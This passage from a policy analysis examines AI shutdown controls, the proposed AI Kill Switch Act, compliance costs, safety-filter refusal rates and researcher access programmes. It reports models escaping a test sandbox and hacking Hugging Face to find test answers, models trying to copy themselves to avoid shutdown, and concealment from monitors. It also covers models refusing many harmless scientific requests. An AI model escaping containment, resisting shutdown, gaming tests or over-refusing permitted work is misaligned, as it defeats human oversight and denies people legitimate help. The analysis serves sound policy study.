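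This confirms that a hostile state can reach a legally required access system, even at large companies with good reason to protect it. It doesn't show that the mandate caused the whole breach. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reports that, according to a senior FBI official, the wiretap systems were one of several targets. Telephone companies keep call records for their own purposes, so hackers could have stolen those without any wiretap law, but the mandate gave them more to steal.

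### What a narrower control would expose

All three cases concern access to what people say or write, which many proposed controls on AI chips would not provide. CNAS maintains that governing chips requires neither secret monitoring nor insecure "back doors". How much an attacker gains by taking over a control depends on what that control can do.

A location check gives an attacker the least to exploit, since it provides no access to data and cannot stop a chip from working. Someone who took over the servers that measure response delays might falsify the results, and could learn roughly where chips are, which would interest a thief or a foreign military.

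An operating licence carries more risk, although a thief who copied the signing key could only approve chips, not stop them. That would defeat the control without harming honest users. To stop chips, an attacker would have to prevent the licence office from issuing renewals until existing licences ran out, for example by disabling its computers. If chips obey stop orders, however, a stolen key would be enough to shut down every chip that accepted it. The attacker could not read a hospital's records, but could halt the AI systems the hospital relied on.

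The reply is weakest for controls that can change after sale. Someone with the manufacturer's firmware key could replace a simple location check with software that did much more. A FlexHEG guarantee processor already has access to nearly all the data entering and leaving a chip, so a flaw in it could expose as much as a wiretap system. The hardware, as well as the law, therefore has to limit what a control can do. Designers could fix its functions permanently, but then they could not repair a flaw discovered after the chips were sold.

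## Shutdown capability and the authority to order a shutdown

In an emergency, the control people need most may be a shutdown capability, which is the technical means to stop an AI system, such as software that blocks it from running. If the government wants the system stopped and the company running it disagrees, the government also needs shutdown authority, which is the legal power to order a stop.

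### Capability and authority can exist separately

In September 2026 OpenAI had the authority to stop a research model running on its own computers, but no reliable way to do it. The model had reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the restrictions on its training environment. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the company's monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the automatic stop did not work, which left staff confused about whether to end the run. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

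A utility can disconnect a US data centre, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power fast enough. If the company refused to act, officials would probably have to go to court. Even a valid order might fail, because officials might not know which building housed the system, and backup generators or batteries could keep it running. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection.

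California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to have the capability for a "full shutdown" before they began training. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would have had to describe when they would use the capability, but the bill would not have given any official an emergency power to order its use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were.

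The EU's AI Act requires a stop function for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. The people overseeing such a system must be able to halt it in a safe state, using a "stop" button or similar procedure. The safe state matters when a system controls machinery, because freezing halfway through a task could be dangerous. The button is for staff of the organisation using the system, while regulators have separate powers to order a product off the market. The stop function is not yet compulsory, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

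### How OpenAI's halt system works

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping work on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives the maximum delay between a decision to stop a job and the end of the model's output as 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, presents this halt system as one of several layers of protection, alongside isolated test environments and monitoring. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

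1. A researcher starts a job, such as an experiment or a test. If the job uses AI agents, it needs an approved safety case, meaning an argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe to run.
2. The job obtains an identification number from Control Room.
3. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the software that runs the model. That software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
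4. To stop the job, a monitoring system tells Control Room to end it. The software running the model then refuses any further requests with that number.

The delay occurs because the software briefly keeps recent approvals to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The stop doesn't depend on the job's own code, which researchers often change and a misbehaving agent might be able to alter.

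If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests. In this respect, Control Room resembles an operating licence that lasts for seconds and that OpenAI controls. A research laboratory loses some working time in a breakdown, but the same design in a hospital's software could leave doctors without a tool they were using. Control Room currently covers only research, and OpenAI has other tools for taking down the models it serves to customers.

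The 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitoring software has decided to stop the job. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, so the decision could take about 50 times as long as the stop. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

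No US law requires OpenAI to keep Control Room. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced a bill that would require shutdown capabilities and authorize the government to order their use. They argue that AI systems increasingly act on their own and may resist human intervention, and that the government lacks a clear process for stopping them (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). A month before the bill was introduced, the Commerce Department had resorted to an export law to shut down two Anthropic models. One supporter of the bill, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, compares the capability to brakes, which let a car go faster because the driver can stop.

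The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) covers AI systems that meet three conditions. The system must have been trained with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must offer it to others through an online service or something similar, and the company and its affiliates together must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

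A threshold set in dollars allows more computation as computing gets cheaper. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent, $100 million buys 50 million hours. At 40% of the chip's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 7 × 10^25 operations, a little below California's threshold of 10^26. If the price of computing halved, the same money would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The bill partly allows for this by telling the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, which also lets the Secretary extend the mandate to more companies without a vote in Congress.

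Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to be able to:

- stop a system from producing output;
- cut off users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considers a risk;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures to match the severity of a risk, such as slowing the system, giving it less computing power, disabling one ability, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The sponsors describe this graduated response as part of the Act, but the text does not oblige the Secretary to require it.

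The bill doesn't explicitly require companies to test their shutdown capability before an emergency. The Secretary could investigate and demand documents, but the bill requires an inspection only after a company has carried out an order. Voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems would follow within 180 days, up to three months after the rules they are meant to help companies meet. Requiring regular drills would have been more useful, since OpenAI discovered during a real incident that its automatic stop did not work.

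### When officials could order a shutdown

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, having consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A covered incident is any of the following, outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that neither the developer nor the operator intended and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
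- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Examples of a loss-of-control scenario include a system changing its own safety restrictions without permission or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The general definition is much broader than these serious examples. A customer-service agent that improved its score by closing complaints without resolving them would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. Officials would not need to show that anyone had been harmed. The main safeguard is that their order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

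The company would carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Department of Homeland Security would get no direct access to companies' servers and no universal switch. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, and report to Congress on the incident and the order.

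A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. If the company used the full 48 hours, the shutdown could therefore last a week before the request was refused without explanation. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill doesn't stop that court from suspending the order while it hears the case. It gives no right of appeal to the hospitals, businesses and other users who depend on the system.

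The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may then improve, because the Democrats will control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest post in the House.

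The idea also has some Republican support in the Senate. John Kennedy of Louisiana planned his own bill in September, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found that senators in both parties expected no AI legislation to advance. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Congress still had no clear consensus on what a final AI law should contain, and that President Trump had objected to anything that might hinder the industry.

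### What the penalties would deter

A company that broke the Act's ordinary rules, for instance by having no way to shut its system down, could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $730 million a year. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. These penalties are severe for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, but much less so for a very large one.

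| Yearly revenue from the AI system | Revenue per day | $2 million penalty as a share of daily revenue | $20 million penalty as a share of daily revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.37 million | 146% | 1,460% |
| $5 billion | $13.7 million | 15% | 146% |
| $50 billion | $137 million | 1.5% | 15% |

A company at the threshold would owe a year's revenue in penalties after defying an emergency order for 25 days. A company with a hundred times the revenue could pay the penalty and still gain by defying the order if its profit from continuing were more than $20 million a day. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, and a court order would probably deter the largest companies more than the penalty would.

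Deterrence also depends on the chance of detection. If a company went a year without a shutdown capability and had a one in ten chance of a penalty for the whole year, its expected penalty would be at most $73 million. Building and maintaining a reliable system could cost more, although a company would also want one for its own protection.

Under a generous exception in the bill, a technical defect that leads to a violation doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault found in a routine check, but the exception doesn't exclude emergencies. If a company's shutdown switch failed during an emergency, no penalty could make the company stop the system, and the company could argue that it had committed no violation as long as it repaired the switch within 30 days of discovering the fault.

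### The Hugging Face breach

The sponsors cite a breach that OpenAI disclosed two days before they introduced the bill. In July 2026 the company was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable internal-only research model, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to reveal the models' full abilities. The models got past the isolation and broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for the answers to the test, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services.

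Even an instant shutdown capability doesn't help a company that doesn't know its model is attacking someone. OpenAI did not know at first that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that the platform had already cancelled them because they were used in the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the attack the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models.

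The Act might not have applied to this breach, which began in a test. Covered incidents exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Officials could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the models had escaped. That reading seems sensible, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a test.

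A second obstacle is that the Act covers companies only in relation to systems they offer to others and earn money from. The research model that did most of the hacking was available only inside OpenAI. The Secretary could try to bring such models under the Act through the yearly update of what it covers. The testing exclusion would be harder to change, because it is part of the definition of a covered incident, and the bill gives the Secretary no power to update that definition.

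The sponsors say their bill addresses both this breach and the problem behind the June order against Anthropic's models, which was that the models were too good at hacking. But having a dangerous ability is not a covered incident either. As written, the Act fits a system that misbehaves after release better than it fits either event the sponsors cite. Congress could fix much of this by covering models in internal use and limiting the testing exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment.

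### Models outside the company's control

A developer may license its model to a cloud company that runs it for customers. The Act handles this reasonably well, because it also covers businesses that operate someone else's model, if they meet the revenue test. Officials could order both companies to stop. The Act would not cover a host with too little revenue to meet the test, though the developer might be able to withdraw its licence.

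If someone steals the weights, or a system copies itself to another computer, the developer's switch won't affect the copy. Semafor reports that AI models have already tried to copy themselves to avoid being switched off. A system's unauthorised access to its own weights would be grounds for a shutdown order, but by then the copy might be running on a computer whose owner knew nothing about it. Officials would have to find that computer and get its owner or a court to act. An expiring chip licence could stop the copy, but few if any AI chips now in use require one.

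An agent may also keep working after losing access to a particular model. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains that an agent consists of a model and a "harness", a small program that gives the model its memory and instructions. If OpenAI cut off access, the harness could switch to a model from Anthropic, Google or a Chinese developer. An emergency order applies to the company whose system was involved in the incident, so it might not reach the next supplier in time. Nguyen thinks the only guaranteed way to stop such an agent would be to shut down the whole internet. That may be too pessimistic for an agent on a known computer, which the owner could disconnect, but his concern is reasonable for an agent that has spread across many machines.

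Open-weight models are even harder to shut down. A developer that published its weights and also sold access online could obey an order by closing its own service while thousands of downloaded copies kept running. The bill directs the Secretary to consider how companies make weights available when deciding whom to cover, but doesn't specify what an open-weight developer would have to be able to do. A rule requiring developers to be able to stop every copy would in effect prohibit covered companies from publishing weights. California's SB 1047 avoided this problem by limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control, which meant that other copies would keep running.

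### Hospitals, power grids and other dependent users

Suppose a hospital network uses a covered system to decide which patients doctors should see first, and the same system begins hiding its actions from monitors at a bank. The government might have good reason to stop the system everywhere, but an abrupt stop could endanger patients even though the system had worked properly in the hospitals. A power company that used the system to balance supply and demand would face a similar problem.

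The bill addresses this risk more clearly in its requirements for rulemaking than in those for emergency orders. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. An emergency order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't separately require officials to weigh the harm the shutdown itself would cause. The company must tell users about the order as far as practicable, but the bill doesn't guarantee them advance warning. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern for businesses that rely on a model.

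Moving users to a backup or an earlier version, one of the graduated measures, could prevent much of this harm. It would work only if the company had kept the older version ready and the hospital had tested its software with it. An earlier version might also share the fault that led to the order. A backup from a different developer would be safer, and switching would be easier because a harness can change models easily. The rules could require covered companies to rehearse the switch with hospitals and power companies, and allow a short transition when the danger was outside those organizations. If the system was attacking the hospital's own network, even a short transition might be too long.

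### The arguments over the bill

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. The bill's text supports his doubt, because officials must determine that an incident has occurred and consult two other parts of the government before they can order a shutdown. The company would usually be faster, and the bill also requires it to have a working switch, which it could use without waiting for an order.

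Thierer also expects that a mandate would create a "false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the rules require. The bill does not prevent companies from doing more, and some might do less without a mandate. The risk is greatest if the department accepts a written description of a switch as proof that the switch works.

Thierer adds that the Act could put American developers at a disadvantage because American law does not govern Chinese systems. The definition of a covered company doesn't mention nationality, so on its face the Act could apply to a Chinese company that earned enough from its model. But an order would be harder to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in the United States. The disadvantage to American companies may still be small, since those large enough to be covered presumably already have some way to take their services offline.

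Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 is fairly clear about who, because the Secretary of Homeland Security gives the order and the company carries it out. It is less clear about what would be shut off, particularly for open-weight models and for agents that can change models. It is weakest on when a shutdown would be justified, since almost any unintended goal could count as a loss of control. Limiting that definition to conduct that causes or threatens serious harm would remove much of the uncertainty, but officials would then have to judge whether an unfamiliar behaviour was dangerous before they could act.

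Thierer's most serious objection is that officials could abuse a switch over a technology that people use to communicate. Reason cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because of fears for free speech. The AI Kill Switch Act has some safeguards against abuse, including the need for an incident, a report to Congress and review by a court. But an order could also require a company to suspend users whom the Secretary considered likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. The suspensions would only have to be a proportionate response to an incident, and the bill does not explicitly require that the users were involved in it. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order, so a justified shutdown could continue long after the danger had passed unless the Secretary lifted it or a court intervened.

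## What mandates would mean for developers and research institutions

Very few organisations would receive an emergency shutdown order, but many more would have to run filters, mark their output, keep records for inspectors or buy chips that need permission to run. An organisation's duties depend largely on the thresholds in each law.

### What it costs to reach the thresholds

Most AI laws set their thresholds in training operations, which makes it hard to tell who exceeds them. The table converts the main thresholds into dollars, assuming as before that an H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40% of its peak speed. The lowest threshold comes from European Commission guidelines. Gomes explains that they treat 10^23 operations, combined with the ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

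| Rule | Threshold | Approximate cost of computing | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10^23 operations | $140,000 | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 operations | $14 million | Risk assessment, safeguards, incident reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $100 million of computing and $500 million of yearly revenue | $100 million | Shutdown capability |
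| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | $140 million | Incident reports, plus a safety framework for the largest companies |

These figures cover one successful training run and leave out staff, data and failed attempts. A university group with a good grant could still cross the lowest threshold, but almost no one except well-funded companies could cross the other three.

Training cost is a poor predictor of some harms, because a model that makes fake nudes can be small and cheap to train. Rules on products therefore often have no size threshold. The EU's nudification ban and its duty to mark AI-generated content apply to a two-person company as well as to Google.

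### Large developers that serve models online

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already filter requests, suspend accounts and take models offline. A mandate would require them to prove, with test results, logs and incident reports, that these controls work. It would also limit their freedom to change the controls.

Anthropic used that freedom in 2026. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests deliberately blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules defining what the filter should catch, consulted experts and retrained the filter. By 7 August it had cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in cybersecurity because the model had become better at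 hacking.

The EU's nudification ban would allow this kind of adjustment, because compliance depends on a safeguard's results. A mandate that required a regulator to approve every change might not allow it. An official who approves a looser filter risks blame for a later attack but is rarely blamed for the experiments that a strict filter prevented, so broad filters could stay in place long after better ones were available.

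### Small firms that build on other companies' models

A small firm that builds its product on someone else's model has few controls to build, since the main filters and the off-switch belong to the supplier. It has to document what its product does and check that the required marks appear in the output. Its product may also fail when the supplier tightens a filter.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act is one of the few estimates of compliance costs that explain their method. It divided the duties for high-risk systems into tasks and multiplied the hours by wages. For an average system costing €170,000, it estimated €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, together about 5% to 9% of the price. The study behind it also estimated that a company starting from nothing would spend €193,000 to €330,000 on a quality-management system,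 which is a heavier burden for a company with only one system to sell than for one that can spread the cost over a hundred. These figures were forecasts about a draft law, and the high-risk duties still do not apply.

Clear rules can also help small firms. The AI Act obliges suppliers of general-purpose models to tell the businesses that build on them what the models can and cannot do, information that a start-up could hardly demand by itself. A recognised test could replace the separate safety questionnaires that hospitals or banks send to their suppliers. If every competitor needs a filter, a firm that pays for a good one is less likely to lose customers to one that has none. The Act also limits fines for small and medium-sized firms to the lower of two maximums, a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover. Under the nudification ban, a firm with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face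 a fine of at most €140,000, not €35 million.

These benefits depend on how easily a firm can tell whether it complies. A missing filing number in a Chinese app is obvious, but a firm may need a lawyer to determine whether its safeguards are "reasonable and adequate", which favors large companies because they have more lawyers.

### Developers that release weights

An open-weight developer would have to finish and document its safety work, including any retraining tests, before release. If the law also made the developer responsible for what other people do to the weights, the only sure way to comply would be not to publish them.

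Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions with AI chips in only 30 countries. Elsewhere, a university or ministry can often download a small model and run it on ordinary servers. Without such models, it would have to send its data to a foreign provider. Gomes expects restrictions to push some users towards unofficial channels that nobody can inspect, and thinks subsidised access to cloud services would keep more of them where their use can be monitored. This is a plausible argument for helping such users, although it doesn't show that every model is safe to publish.

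### The research and open-source exemptions

The AI Kill Switch Act exempts organisations that operate a model, or offer it to others, "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". The exemption currently makes little difference, since few universities or charities reach the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million a year from a model. It would matter more if the Secretary of Homeland Security lowered that threshold in the yearly update of the bill's definitions. The House text makes the update subject to the exemption, so a purely academic laboratory would remain exempt. A university that also let a drug company pay to use its model could lose the exemption, because its use would no longer be "only" academic or non-commercial.

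The EU AI Act has separate exemptions for research and for open-source releases. It does not apply to systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes most research and testing before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions.

Open-source systems are largely exempt too, unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans, or have marking or disclosure duties. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under an open licence, together with its weights and information about its design and use, can skip much of the technical documentation. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The documentation exemption does not apply if the developer charges for the model or if the model poses systemic risk.

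Suppose a university group spends $200,000 on computing to train a general language model that is unusually good at chemistry. That buys about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, just over the EU's lowest threshold. While the group uses the model only for research, neither the EU law nor the American bill would affect it. Then three members start a company and sell access to drug makers. In the EU, the company takes on the duties of a general-purpose model provider as soon as it puts the model on the market. The American bill would still not cover the company, because the model's computing cost was one five-hundredth of the bill's threshold and the company earns far less than $500 million. If its revenue started at $10 million and doubled every year, it would take six years to pass the revenue threshold.

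If a laboratory spends $10 million training a model and publishes the weights under an open licence, the EU requires little more than the copyright policy and the data summary. If it spends $20 million, training passes 10^25 operations and the full duties for systemic risk apply, even if the laboratory is a charity. The American bill would cover neither model, and it probably wouldn't cover a $200 million model either if the laboratory only published the weights. An official might argue that a download site counts as an online service or "other similar mechanism", but the bill would still apply only if the laboratory had the required revenue.

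The EU's exemptions therefore end early for a university spin-off. The bill's conditions exclude developers that only publish weights, whose models would be hardest to shut down. Congress could cover these developers without burdening spin-offs by keeping the computing threshold and dropping the revenue test for models with published weights. It would then have to decide what these developers can reasonably do about copies they don't control.

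### What an exemption leaves in place

Universities and independent researchers would have to build very little themselves, but exempting them from a mandate would not remove the controls from the equipment they buy. A chip maker is unlikely to produce a separate version for universities, and smugglers would want that version if it existed. An astronomy department would therefore buy chips with the same location checks or licence requirements as everyone else's. If its machines are disconnected from the internet, a server cannot check their location by measuring response time, so someone may have to inspect them in person. If the chips need licences, someone has to renew them so that they don't expire during a simulation.

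Many researchers also depend on commercial models. A university exempt from the mandate would still get only the outputs that the provider's filter allows, and would lose access to the model if officials ordered the provider to shut it down.

Nationality rules can exclude individual members of a research group. US export rules generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Universities can usually publish basic research freely, but this freedom doesn't cover a restricted model that a company supplies in confidence. A laboratory might then have to bar some of its students from a tool their colleagues rely on. The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models affected foreign employees in a similar way.

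### When filters block legitimate research

A filter for rare harmful requests, like a classifier for rare forbidden training runs, mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 legitimate requests and 100 harmful ones, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests but also flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It produces 10,000 false alarms and 90 true ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would need about 840 hours, or about five months of full-time work, to check them all.

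Anthropic has reported rates much lower than 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that flagged 0.05% of the company's real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. If every flag was a mistake, these rates would mean about 500 and 3,800 false alarms in the example of a million requests. But most traffic has nothing to do with biology or chemistry. If biologists sent 1,000 of the million requests and received all 500 false alarms, the newer filter would block half of their requests.

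For researchers, the more useful measure is how often a filter or model refuses scientific work. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote protein-design tasks in groups of three. Each group repeated the same task with three different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. In May 2026 they gave the tasks to 19 models, five times each.

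The models refused 20% of the requests about harmless human proteins. Several refused none, while Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6. A laboratory that switched to the newer version would have lost 21 of the 47 harmless tasks. Both versions refused every request in the most sensitive group, so the newer version's added strictness made no difference there. Those requests also had legitimate research purposes. One was for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards an antidote.

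Nearly all the Anthropic refusals cited safety policy in similar ways. Weidener and colleagues think this suggests the refusals reflect the whole service, including any filters around the model, so a researcher might get different results by accessing the same weights another way.

Refusals are especially disruptive when an AI agent runs a whole experiment, because one refusal can stop every later step. If each of five steps had an independent 20% chance of refusal, about a third of the runs would finish.

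The measured rate also depends heavily on the questions. *SciHazard* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 74.8% of harmless scientific questions but only 54.5% of harmful ones. The same model refused 32.3% of the harmless tasks in RefusalBench. GPT-5.4 did better in SciHazard but still rejected 26% of the harmless questions. A company that could choose its own test could therefore pick one that gave it a favorable rate.

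Better filters are possible. In RefusalBench, Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the harmless requests and 82% of the most sensitive ones. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and found that most answered the large majority of harmless biology questions. It also found that a model can refuse more of the dangerous questions without becoming less useful for the rest.

A specialised tool may do better still. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a tool that screens genome-engineering plans and refused none of 288 legitimate ones. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 1.03%, or about 10,300 in the example above. The plans also followed fixed templates, so they didn't test how the tool would handle researchers' own wording.

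If a mandate applied China's 5% limit on wrongful refusals to RefusalBench's harmless requests, seven of the 19 models would fail, including all four from Anthropic.

### Access by approval

Anthropic also approves users individually for research that its safeguards would otherwise block. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable, the public version, blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing. Fable still blocks most biology research tasks and high-risk security work, and passes those requests to a less capable model.

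Mythos is for cybersecurity specialists and life scientists whom Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research by AI agents, which shows that Fable's filters have little effect on science as a whole. Lack of access to Mythos mainly affects people in the blocked fields.

Life scientists apply through one programme and security specialists through another. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security work:

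| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

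Anthropic decides whom to admit, and reviews applications for the highest level with the US government. It can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the programme offers no appeal to anyone outside the company.

Independent researchers cannot get past the lowest level, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent evidence of its work, so a new firm has to wait. Universities may apply, but Anthropic lists evidence requirements for in-house security teams, testing firms and government teams. An academic group that writes attack tools to study them fits none of these descriptions well.

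Approval normally covers only an organisation's own security work. A firm needs separate permission for each service it sells, and cannot yet get permission for a product that lets customers prompt the model. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos for 30 days by default, which may rule out using the model for some confidential work.

Some of Anthropic's other schemes are equally selective. Its subscription plan for scientists is open to laboratory heads at academic or nonprofit institutions, although any researcher can apply for credits worth up to $50,000 per project. In a rare-disease grant programme, the company said that projects likely to trigger its biology filter might be eligible for exemptions, which left the decision to the company.

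However, access has widened quickly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's restricted programme grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in June 2026. Individuals can now apply too. In the same article, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued that a capability limited to 200 organisations barely helps the industry.

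A government could make such vetting compulsory. Researchers would then need legal permission, which a hostile official could withhold. But they might also gain protections that a private company does not have to offer, such as published criteria, written reasons for decisions and court review. A fair public procedure could be an improvement for a researcher whom Anthropic has already turned away.

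### Legal protection for people who test safeguards

Testing a safeguard requires attacking it, and a provider may be unable to tell a tester from a criminal. To check their models, Weidener and colleagues sent each one 15 requests that any well-designed model should refuse, five times each. A provider could reasonably suspend an account for sending fewer requests of this kind.

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. AI companies would promise not to sue researchers who tested their models in good faith and disclosed flaws responsibly. They would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and an independent review or a proper appeal would settle who qualified. More than 350 people signed a letter in support.

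US law forbids people to break the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In October 2024 the Librarian declined researchers' request for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. The US Copyright Office, which advises the Librarian, had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. An existing exemption for security research remained, but it does not clearly cover studying whether a model gives biased or dangerous answers. The next decision is due in 2027.

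Protection has since grown mostly through voluntary promises. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the outside evaluators they admit, if the evaluators follow certain rules. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding security flaws, published a standard promise for AI companies to adopt. Anthropic had outsiders test Fable 5's safeguards through a programme of this kind. However, its approval scheme for security work relaxes only its cybersecurity filters. The rest of its usage policy still applies, so approved researchers aren't entitled to attack its biology filter.

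These promises help only the researchers a company admits. Others still risk losing their accounts, and mandates could add legal penalties. China already bans tools for maliciously removing AI labels, and the original Chip Security Act would have made manufacturers report attempts to tamper with chips. A university team that opened a chip to test its enclosure could be mistaken for smugglers removing the tracker. A law against tampering would therefore need an explicit exception for good-faith testing. The exception would have to include tests the manufacturer has not approved, because manufacturers have little reason to invite tests their products might fail.

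## How central control could lead to misuse, lock-in and abuse of power

Built-in controls give some people power over other people's computing. The danger depends on whether the people who hold this power can use it for their own ends, and for how long.

### The four powers in a control

Control over AI is centralised when one person or body, or a few that answer to the same superior, can restrict many AI systems that belong to others. A built-in control involves four powers, which different people may hold:

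- power over the rule, meaning the power to decide what the control allows;
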